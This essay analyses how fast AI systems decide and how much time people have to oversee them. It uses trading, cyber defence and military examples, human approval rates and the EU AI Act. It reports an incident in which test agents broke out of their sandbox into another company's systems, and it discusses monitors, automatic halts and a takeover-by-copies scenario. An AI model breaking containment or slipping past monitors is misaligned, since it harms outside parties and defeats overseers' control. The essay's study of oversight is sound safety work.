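But the extra charge has fallen quickly. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 4.6 launched at up to six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

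The charge hardly matters for an important decision. If delay costs a company $200,000 per day, as in the earlier factory example, fast mode with Fable 5.2 saves 32 minutes, worth about $4,400, for $8. We should expect companies to buy the fastest service they can get for their most urgent decisions. But the most capable model may not be available at the highest speed. OpenAI announced Ultrafast for Sol three weeks before it released the more capable Astra.

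### Quicker answers or longer thinking

A customer with a faster model can get the same answer sooner or let the model think longer in the same time. Artificial Analysis' results for GPT-6 Astra show what each choice would gain. The score combines tests of office work, programming and science, and the last column assumes that everything in a task speeds up by a factor of 2.5:

| Effort setting | Score | Minutes per task | Minutes at 2.5 times the speed |
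|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 7.7 |

With fast mode, someone who uses the high setting could cut the wait from 8.0 minutes to 3.2, or switch to the maximum setting and gain two points for about the same wait as before. In practice, both would take somewhat longer, because fast mode does not speed up the programs and websites that the model uses.

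Some evidence suggests that people prefer the shorter wait, at least while they are at the screen. SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget in April 2026 on the fast mode of Opus 4.6, though this may have been only about 40% of its tokens, since fast tokens cost six times as much. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many SemiAnalysis engineers refused to switch. Barnett relied on the opposite choice, made by people who accepted a slower GPT-4 because its answers were better.

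Erdil's model also suggests that customers value speed highly. To match the speeds companies offered, he had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. This estimate is indirect and comes from a period when most people used language models in live conversation.

A customer running a long task without supervision has less reason to pay for speed if nobody is waiting for the result, and may prefer to spend the money on more thinking. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and work with tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. It also advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work on ambiguous problems for days.

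Some progress has made systems both faster and better. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use and took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of delays, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

The number of tokens used per task shows no clear trend. Newer models needed fewer tokens on most of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks, and Astra used the fewest of any agent in Artificial Analysis' programming tests. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading earlier text by 75%, which suggests that the newer model did more work on each task. Token use also varies widely between developers. Fable 5.1 wrote about 110 million tokens across Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, twice as many as Astra at its maximum setting.

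A third use of speed is to fit more rounds of work into a day. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, it expects them to complete several rounds in one working day. Researchers would still need time to read the results of each round, and that time would make up a larger share of the total as the model got faster.

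## When deadlines and rivals reward speed over quality

A faster system can be used to get quicker answers or to allow longer thinking, and the better choice depends on the harm delay causes. In the earlier factory example, each day of delay cost a fixed $200,000. In other cases, delay may do no harm until a deadline, after which an answer is worthless, or it may bring a risk that the situation changes or a rival acts first.

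Suppose a company gains $1 million if it makes the right choice and nothing if it makes the wrong one. A fast system answers at once and is right 70% of the time, so its answer is worth $700,000 on average. A slow system is right 90% of the time but takes *D* hours:

| What delay costs | Average value of the slow answer | Fast system is better after |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per hour | $900,000 − $10,000 × *D* | 20 hours |
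| Everything, after a 12-hour deadline | $900,000, then nothing | 12 hours |
| Everything, once a rival acts or the situation changes (at a random time, 10 hours on average) | $900,000 × e^(−*D*/10) | 2.5 hours |

If the stakes are ten times higher, the slow system can take 200 hours in the first row instead of 20. The limits in the other two rows stay the same, because delay there destroys a share of the value rather than a fixed amount. Barnett expected people to wait longer for more important decisions. That makes sense when each hour of delay loses the same amount of value, as the standard theory of decision thresholds assumes, but higher stakes are no reason to wait longer when the opportunity may disappear.

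### Answers that arrive after the deadline

In an automated laboratory, a chemical reaction continues while a language model works on a decision. If the model answers too late, the laboratory's software takes a preset fallback, such as rejecting the sample. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulated this with samples of optical fibre and semiconductor particles. The model received a few noisy measurements and had to accept the sample, reject it or keep working on it. Accepting a good sample earned one point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and rejecting earned nothing. Because the simulation was fully specified, the researchers could calculate the best choice each time and measure the model's regret, meaning how much less its choices were worth on average than the best ones.

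When time was ignored, thinking cut the regret of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 from 0.268 to 0.057. Most of the regret without thinking came from asking to keep working on samples that the model should have accepted. The prompt gave the cutoff and the length of each action, but the model had to work out for itself that no further work would fit. Part of the gain from thinking therefore came from realising that it had run out of time. Higher effort settings brought no detectable further gain. Thinking also brought no detectable gain for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose regret was already 0.062 in its fast mode.

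Barazandeh and colleagues then enforced deadlines on 600 new decisions in which the only options were accept and reject. With 60 seconds allowed, Haiku scored 0.123 points more per decision when it thought first than when it answered directly. With 2.1 seconds, the advantage was only 0.005 points, because nearly half of the answers with thinking came too late. In another test, the clock started when the measurement became available, as it would in a laboratory. Preparing and pacing the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, so almost every answer, with or without thinking, missed the shorter deadline.

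An obvious way to estimate what a slow mode is worth is to multiply the share of answers that arrive on time by the average quality of all its answers. This goes wrong if late answers are better than punctual ones. Suppose that answers improve on the fallback by 0.2 on average and half arrive on time. The estimate is 0.1. But if the punctual half improve on it by only 0.05 and the late half by 0.35, the system actually delivers 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. When every answer is usable, the size of the error is

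overestimate = *t* × (1 − *t*) × (*v*_late − *v*_on time)

where *t* is the share on time and each *v* is an average improvement over the fallback.

Haiku's answers followed this pattern. Barazandeh and colleagues recorded its answers to another 1,200 decisions and checked which would have met a 2.1-second deadline. With thinking, 45% of answers were on time. Those answers improved on rejection by 0.05 on average, while the late ones improved on it by 0.25. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average improvement, even after allowing for differences between types of decision, gave an estimate of 0.047 per decision, about the same as fast mode, but thinking delivered only 0.023. A repeat with 300 decisions confirmed that this method overestimates the benefit of thinking, but did not confirm that fast mode was better.

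In thinking mode, nearly all the answers that arrived on time involved no thinking. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking were worth about ten times as much as those with none, but none of these longer-thinking answers arrived within 2.1 seconds. We can't tell how much of their value came from the thinking, because the model may have thought longest about the decisions where it had the most to gain. The fallback for late answers also matters. When the researchers rescored the answers as if a late one led to accepting the sample, the same multiplication understated the advantage of thinking at some deadlines.

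Deadlines also did the most damage to strong models on hard decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 seconds on hard ones. Sonnet's fast mode delivered the most value within 2.1 seconds, but Opus, with a paid option for faster output, did best at every deadline of 4 seconds or more. A busy server makes the problem worse. When the researchers raised simultaneous requests to one chip from 8 to 56, its throughput tripled, but the share of answers with thinking that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1.4%.

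### Decisions that stay in force while events move on

Many systems have no single deadline, but keep applying their last decision until a new one replaces it. For example, a call centre has to pause its recorder while a customer reads out card details. If the software takes two seconds to notice, the recorder captures two seconds of card numbers, even if the software then makes the right decision. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) therefore scores a model by the share of time its current decision is correct. Its eight invented scenarios cover software debugging, an assembly station, support calls and voice-controlled presentations.

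When the right decision changes, even a model that always chooses correctly is left with its old decision until it responds. If it takes 2.4 seconds to respond and the right decision changes every six seconds, its decision is out of date 40% of the time.

Lin and Wang recorded each model's answers with new information arriving every two seconds, then calculated the scores for intervals from half a second to eight seconds. Averaged over that range, the results were:

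| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy if time is ignored | Share of time correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Low | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | None | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | – | 62.4% | 58.5% |

Astra's losses came almost entirely from delay. It hardly ever made a mistake, but it took more than two seconds to answer, and its decisions were out of date for 47% of the time. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, answered in under a quarter of a second. Its losses came mainly from poor judgement, with poor decisions for 35% of the time. Without reasoning, Terra answered 0.8 seconds sooner and did slightly better overall, because it still got most decisions right. Luna answered 1.1 seconds sooner without reasoning, but its accuracy halved and its score fell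 by a third.

The models' ranking depends on how fast the situation changes. With eight seconds between updates, Astra did best, with a correct decision in force 87.5% of the time. The scenarios are artificial and give little evidence of how often the right decision changes in real call centres or factories, so the ranking matters less than why the models lost.

### When a rival can act first

A slow decider can also lose to a faster rival that makes worse decisions. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models fight each other in a war game. When the models took turns and could think for as long as they liked, the reasoning model Kimi-K2-Thinking won every match. When the game ran in real time, it won 21% of its matches. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 without extended reasoning won 23% of its turn-based matches and 73% in real time. The opponents differed between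 the two formats, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Speed also depended on the hosting, and Li and colleagues attribute part of the success of GLM-4.6, which came first in the real-time games, to fast servers.

Deciding faster doesn't help a model if its decisions are bad enough. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, built a trading simulation in which faster models got better prices. They sped models up by compressing them, which means storing their numbers less precisely and, beyond some point, makes them less accurate. Their 14-billion-parameter model earned 17% in a day when it took 1.3 seconds per decision, and 27% when compressed to take 0.7 seconds. Further compression made its decisions so poor that it earned nothing. A model half the size lost 3% at 0.6 seconds per decision and 13% at 0.4 seconds, because it was making poor trades more quickly.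 The simulation covered two shares on a single day, so the exact returns mean little.

These results suggest an argument that competition will remove slow deliberation even if everyone would prefer to keep it. Suppose that two companies compete for a $1 million prize, using the fast and slow systems from the first example. The first right decision wins the prize, and a wrong one leaves it to the other company. If both use the same kind of system, each is equally likely to go first. The first company's average winnings are then:

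| | Rival is fast | Rival is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Company is fast | $455,000 | $700,000 |
| Company is slow | $270,000 | $495,000 |

The company earns more with the fast system whatever the rival does. The rival can reason the same way, so both end up with fast systems and earn $455,000 each, although they would have earned $495,000 each if both had stayed with slow ones.

The argument depends on mistakes costing the company little. If a wrong decision also costs the company that makes it $1 million, two slow companies earn $440,000 each on average, and one that switches to the fast system alone earns only $400,000, so neither has a reason to speed up. But if both are already fast, each earns $260,000 and would earn only $240,000 by slowing down alone, so both could stay fast even though they would earn more if both were slow.

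### Trading, cyber defence and military command

The value of speed is best documented in trading. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out. The failed attempts show who lost each race to trade on a price that had just become outdated. Traders raced about 537 times a day over each large company's shares. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and gained about £2. They estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

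These races show how much competition can shorten reaction times when the right response is obvious and only the first to respond gets paid. We can't infer from them how long an AI system would think about an investment, because a language model running at 50 tokens per second takes 20 milliseconds to write a single token, which is at least 2,000 times the usual winning margin.

The value of speed depends partly on an exchange's rules. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so one trader always comes first, even if everyone reacts to the same news with the same technology. If an exchange collected orders over a short interval and handled them together, a lead of a few microseconds would rarely matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending races to trade first would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. Weaker measures may do less. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019)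 describes a laboratory market in which participants could pay for faster technology. Delays that affected traders unequally reduced this spending by only 20%, and a delay that was the same for everyone didn't reduce it at all.

The official sources on cyber defence describe how fast attacks have become but don't estimate the value of a faster response. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in July 2026 that AI lets attackers do in minutes some things that used to take weeks, which leaves defenders less time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. The agency's answer is a national system of AI agents, which SecurityWeek reports is meant to provide "machine speed cyber defense".

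The US Air Force has timed AI systems against its own staff in simulated battles. In one experiment, people produced three plans of attack in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, or roughly 400 times as many per minute (Breaking Defense, 2025). But some of the AI's plans would not have worked. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's results from a later experiment, in which AI systems took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes. In that experiment, 97% of the best AI system's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's plans. These are early results from the organisation that ran the tests. One officer who took part described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions".

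The Air Force measured only the time it takes to make a plan, and people still chose which one to carry out. If a commander needs 15 minutes to choose, the total time falls by about half, from 34 minutes to 16, even though planning is 19 times faster. The commander's 15 minutes then make up nearly all of the delay, and an army that fears a faster enemy will want to shorten them.

### Slow preparation and fast execution

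The main reply to the argument from competition is that a system can do its slow thinking before it has to compete. Trading firms develop a strategy in advance and build it into software or hardware that reacts within microseconds. Much of cyber defence works in a similar way. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* recommends using AI to strengthen systems ahead of time as well as to automate the response to attacks. *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, from Northern Ireland's Cyber Security Centre, advises businesses to have a tested plan ready so that they can react quickly.

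Competition may even increase the value of slow preparation, because if two sides react equally fast, the one with the better plan should win. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, once attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding weaknesses, the advantage will move to whatever those tools can't yet do.

However, preparation can also become a race. When someone discloses a new software flaw, attackers and defenders start work at the same time, and a defender who spends a week on the perfect repair may be too late. Preparation also helps only if the planner foresaw roughly what would happen. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three simple video games that kept running while the AI thought. In one version, a reasoning model wrote a program in advance to choose the moves.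 This helped in a game about crossing a busy road, where a simple rule works well. In the other two games, which involved planning around obstacles and cooperating with a partner, the programs did worse than plans the model made during the game.

### A slow planner with a fast controller

Wen and colleagues had more success when they ran two models at once. A slow planner reasoned about long-term strategy, and a fast controller chose each move using the latest state of the game and whatever the planner had written so far. They compared this pair with the planner and the controller working alone, scoring each from 0 to 1:

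| Change in the game | Planner alone | Controller alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times less time per move | 0.92 to 0.05 | Little change | 0.90 to 0.58 |
| From easy to hard | – | 0.89 to 0.15 | 0.88 to 0.50 |

The planner alone failed under time pressure because it kept following outdated plans. The controller alone kept up but fell into traps that a little planning would have avoided. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng et al., 2025) uses a similar division for simulated rescue work. A fast module carries out a stored plan while a slower one monitors for changes and corrects it.

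One model can also learn to do both jobs. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two arcade games that kept running while it reasoned. They showed it each new state as it reasoned and gradually sped up the games. When the time between updates fell from 400 tokens to 50, the model lost 18% of its score on familiar tasks. The same model trained on games that waited for it lost at least 97%. Even at the highest speed, the models trained to reason under time pressure did at least as well as one trained to act without reasoning. So time pressure shortened their reasoning but didn't make it useless, at least in simple games.

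A system that combines slow planning with fast reactions has no single decision time. The essay *Ultra Instinct* compares decisions to a spectrum of frequencies, from choosing projects to swerving to avoid a crash, and argues that a complete AI system will have to cover a wide range of it. Suppose a cyber-defence system spends six hours working out which computers to disconnect in each kind of attack. When an attack comes, a controller picks the matching rule and disconnects a computer in 50 milliseconds. The decision took 50 milliseconds if measured from the alarm, but more than six hours if measured from when the system began to consider such attacks.

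The six-hour figure is more informative if the controller only looks up a rule, because the planner has already made the important choice and somebody could have read the rules before the attack. If the planner left the controller to judge whether an unfamiliar event counts as an attack, the important choice took 50 milliseconds.

The result also depends on whether the fast or the slow model prevails when they disagree. Lin and Wang combined the recorded answers of fast and slow models to test how well a slow model could correct a fast one. The best pair had a correct decision in force 69% of the time, more than any model alone. But in one pair, with updates every second, letting late corrections replace newer decisions cut the score from 57% to 49%. It worked better to ignore a correction if the fast model had already responded to newer information. Under that rule, the fast model's decision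 stands more often as events move faster.

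## Whether slow decisions give people time to intervene

An AI system that deliberates for 40 minutes and then acts in two seconds may give people 40 minutes to stop it, or only two seconds. To see the difference, we can divide an action into four stages. The system works out what to do (deliberation), settles on an action (commitment), and carries it out (execution). The fourth stage is the lasting effect, which nobody can prevent or undo, so the intervention window closes when it begins.

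### Working out the window

Suppose a system takes 40 minutes to decide whether to move a company's cash to another bank, and the transfer then takes two seconds and can't be reversed. If overseers can see from the start that the system is leaning towards the transfer, they have up to 40 minutes to intervene. If the transfer needs a person's approval, they can take 40 minutes or longer, because the system has to wait for an answer. Otherwise they have only the two seconds that the transfer takes, because they see no sign of the decision before it starts.

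Four human steps have to fit inside the window:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ window

If these take 5, 15, 5 and 1 minutes, people need 26 minutes in all, so the first sign has to appear within the first 14 minutes of deliberation. A faster service could easily remove that margin. At 2.5 times the speed, the system would deliberate for only 16 minutes, so people would be too late even if they could see the plan from the start.

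The time to notice a new plan depends on how often the overseer checks. An overseer who checks every 30 minutes may take up to 30 minutes to notice one. The other three steps take 21 minutes, so in the 40-minute case the overseer has to notice within 19 minutes, which happens about 63% of the time. Even that figure holds only if the overseer can read and trust the system's reasoning.

People can also intervene after the system has acted. If a bank could cancel an AI system's transfer for an hour afterwards, people would have that hour to stop it even if they had seen none of the system's deliberation. Making an action reversible may often be easier than slowing the system down or monitoring its reasoning.

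### Costly deliberation and the number of copies

Some people who study AI governance think slow, expensive thinking is good for oversight. Ord argues that if the first human-level systems rely on large amounts of inference-time compute, they may at first cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study these systems and show them to policymakers before the systems transform society.

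Ord's earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), includes a rule of thumb that allows a rough calculation. In it, a tenfold increase in inference-time compute improves a model about 0.7 times as much, on a logarithmic scale, as a tenfold increase in training compute. To gain as much as 100 times the training compute would bring, a developer would therefore need about 720 times as much inference:

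10^(2/0.7) ≈ 720

Chips that could run a million copies of the original model would run about 1,400 of the improved one. If all the extra inference went into one long chain of thought, a system running at 100 times human speed would slow to about a seventh of human speed. The calculation overstates the contrast somewhat, because a model trained with 100 times the compute would usually be larger and so also need more compute to run.

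In one scenario, the developer of the first human-level AI uses its training chips to run several hundred million copies, which outmanoeuvre humanity by speed and numbers. OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task on one set of puzzles at its most expensive setting. At that price, a hundred million copies each doing one task a day would cost $300 billion a day. The scenario is much less plausible as long as the price stays near that level.

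Slower decisions should also need fewer overseers. If people review every decision, then

people needed = decisions under way × review time ÷ decision time

If 1,000 copies each make a decision every four minutes, and each decision takes a person 26 minutes to review, the owner would need 6,500 people on duty to review every decision. If each decision takes a hundred times as long, the owner would need only 65. The number is also 65 if the owner instead uses the extra computation for parallel attempts, and so runs only ten four-minute decisions at once.

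This saving depends on review time staying the same as deliberation grows. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes about 18 times as fast as a person reads, so reading all of its output would take about 18 people per stream of text, however slow the decisions were. Overseers benefit from slow decisions only if they can judge a plan without following all the work behind it.

### Why the protection may not last

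The price of a given ability tends to fall, and developers have recently seen it fall roughly tenfold each year. At that rate, a system that is now a hundred times too expensive becomes affordable in two years. Its owner can then run a hundred times as many copies on the same budget.

Developers may also be able to turn slow thinking into fast thinking. Ord describes how Google DeepMind did this with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program searched through possible moves before choosing one, and DeepMind trained its neural network to predict the result of the search. The improved network made the next search better, and DeepMind repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, which is about the level of a strong professional. If the same method worked for language models, a decision that took 40 minutes in one version might take seconds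 in a later one. Ord doubts this will be easy, because the cycle might soon stop producing gains, and as of October 2025 no laboratory had visibly made it work for language models.

A company could also keep its slowest and most capable model for itself and use it to train cheaper ones. Outsiders would then miss the chance Ord hopes they will have to study such systems while the systems are still expensive to run.

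A shortage of copies also does little to prevent harm from a few important decisions. Ord notes that somebody could use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference on a small number of tasks. A government could plan a cyberattack this way even if there weren't enough chips to make a million such plans.

Where agents are cheap enough, people already run several at once. According to a summary of research on OpenAI's Codex agent, *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*, 28.6% of OpenAI staff managed five or more agents at the same time during the week of the study. On 11 June 2026, the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours, and those of an employee at the 99th percentile ran for 71 hours. Someone supervising 71 hours of work in an eight-hour day would have to cover nearly nine hours of it every hour. OpenAI's staff are unusual, though, as about two thirds of other users never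 ran two sessions at once.

### How long agents run between check-ins

Most runs are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn starts when the user sends a message and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. But the longest turns grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling slightly.

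*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from the first week of June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, and one in ten lasted more than six and a half minutes. Because the average was also about six and a half minutes, the longest tenth of turns must account for at least two thirds of total running time. So although a typical user hears from the agent about once a minute, the agent does most of its work in much longer stretches.

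These figures come from tools that programmers mostly use at their desks, and they leave out work that people leave running overnight. The robotics company Nuro, for example, has agents that run overnight and deliver finished code for review in the morning. If such an agent makes a mistake in its first hour, people may not notice for another seven hours or more. People are also handing over bigger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that in May 2026, over 70% of Codex users gave it a task that would take a person more than an hour, although the agent may have needed only minutes.

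Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they are watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, although 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which suggests that users interrupt out of impatience as well as vigilance.

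People seem to be less involved in more complex tasks. Anthropic estimates that 87% of actions in the simplest tasks on its developer platform had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Since long deliberation is most useful on complex tasks, people may well watch the slowest decisions least.

### What people do when asked to approve

Requiring human approval can give people any amount of time to intervene, but they may not use it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is how they respond to dangerous commands.

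Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran, whatever the tester answered. Only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a second model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

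Using both would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. The two together would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because mistakes in the artificial test environment could not destroy anything of theirs. Even so, a person who catches one dangerous command in seven is a weak safeguard, and the drop in the catch rate over the session suggests that frequent requests make it weaker.

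People do look more carefully at some requests. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval before starting work, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may have rejected most of those plans because they wanted something different rather than because they saw a danger, but they had evidently read them. Claude Code presents a plan once, and the plan covers the whole task. For a system that deliberates slowly, this is probably the best time to ask for approval, because it has done most of its thinking but has not yet acted.

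### Three failures and their timing

Official accounts of two failures in financial markets, together with the companies' own accounts of an AI incident in July 2026, show how people used the time they had:

| Event | First sign | Serious trouble began | People or software stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 2:32 pm | about 2:41 pm | 2:45:28 pm |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 8:01 am | 9:30 am | about 10:15 am |
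| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | late May | 11 July | 19 July |

The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated the flash crash jointly. At 2:32 pm, a fund company started a program to sell stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored price and time, so it sold faster as trading volume rose. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours over a similar sale. The danger came from the speed of execution, since people had made the decision to sell and could take as long as they liked to make it.

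At 2:45:28 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause worked by giving buyers' orders time to arrive, not by giving people time to think, because five seconds is far too short for a person to understand a crash. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, which reversed part of the effect.

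Staff at Knight Capital, a trading firm, had left old code active on one of eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30 am, the firm's system began sending unintended orders. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight made over four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error since 8:01 am, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trading started, staff noticed the problem but didn't understand it, and they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly.

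Neither case involved a machine that deliberated, so both are evidence about execution and response rather than slow decisions. The 2026 incident is closer to the forecasters' question because its AI agents reasoned at length. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

An internal team at OpenAI saw early signs in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The agents first reached Hugging Face's internal systems on Saturday 11 July and stayed active there until 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published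 on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led it to act. It began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By the next day it had blocked new runs and connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the first run about eight and a half days after the first break-in and nearly eight weeks after the first signs in May.

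So people had plenty of time to intervene, and more would probably not have helped. They noticed something in May and again in June but did not understand how serious it was. Slow deliberation gives people more time, but in this case they failed at the steps they had to complete in that time.

### Approval before irreversible acts

The data on approvals suggest that agents should ask people for permission less often. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer platform are irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. Requiring approval only for those would mean one request for every 125 actions. Claude itself classified each action for this estimate, and Anthropic can't always see what happens afterwards, so some actions that look reversible may not be.

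Whether approval is worth the wait depends on how often it prevents a mistake. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a serious error, reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, and each approval takes ten minutes. If delay costs $200,000 per day, as in the earlier factory example, ten minutes costs about $1,400. The approval then pays for itself only if an error would cost more than

$1,400 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136) ≈ $10 million

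If reviewers caught 89% of errors, the figure would fall to about $1.6 million. Better reviewing therefore makes approval worthwhile for many more decisions.

Approval also slows ordinary work. Among business customers that adopted Anthropic's automated check, its users complete about 25% more code changes than those who approve actions by hand, though the most productive users may have been the most eager to adopt it. When a situation is getting worse by the minute, waiting for approval can do more harm than the mistake it is meant to prevent. If a security system has to wait ten minutes before it disconnects an infected computer, the infection can spread during that time. Anyone can reconnect the computer later, so it makes more sense to let the system act at once and keep approval for steps such as deleting data.

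### Compulsory delays

A company can also make a system wait for a fixed time between committing to an action and executing it. An hour's delay on the cash transfer would increase the time to intervene from two seconds to an hour, even if the overseer couldn't see the deliberation. Unlike an approval rule, a delay doesn't require anyone to respond when all is well. But an overseer who checks only once a day has about a 4% chance of checking during that hour, so the delay needs an accompanying alert.

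The cost of delay depends on the situation. For the $900,000 answer in the earlier comparison of fast and slow systems, an extra hour costs $10,000 if each hour of waiting costs the same, about $86,000 if a rival may act first, and the full $900,000 if a deadline falls within that hour. A fixed delay therefore suits routine, irreversible acts such as large payments better than emergencies, and competitors will push to shorten it wherever speed wins business.

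### Automatic halts

Since the flash crash, US regulators have expanded automatic halts in the stock market. If the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays outside a set band. A halt doesn't disrupt trading until something triggers it, but then it also stops people who have good reasons to trade. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds, which made it hard to work out what funds holding those stocks were worth.

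A halt also has to be triggered by the right measure. Of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by mistake, 37 moved in price by more than 10% with Knight doing most of the trading, according to the SEC. A limit on the firm's own losses or positions would have caught the problem much sooner than a limit on prices.

Some AI companies now use similar rules. If Anthropic's automated check blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds.

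In June, OpenAI's staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to stop it unless they could show it was safe, so they would no longer need to understand the problem fully before acting. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that judgement in hindsight, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

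A pause one hour after the warning would have been quick enough for an intrusion that lasted days, but at Knight it would have come 15 minutes after the trading had ended. Such a rule would also interrupt work. A team with ten severe alerts a week, nine of them false, would lose 18 hours of useful running time a week if each pause lasted two hours. That matters little for a test, but a hospital or power grid that relied on the system would need something to take over during the pause.

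People can also shorten their own steps in the inequality. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It has also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. In the 26-minute example, cutting the time to understand from 15 minutes to three would help as much as having the AI deliberate for 12 more minutes.

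### The duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, which Anthropic's experiment exposed.

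The duty was set to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for people to intervene. If a provider installed a stop button on a system that acts in two seconds, regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counted as effective oversight. The article requires approval in only one case, when a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control where this requirement would be disproportionate.

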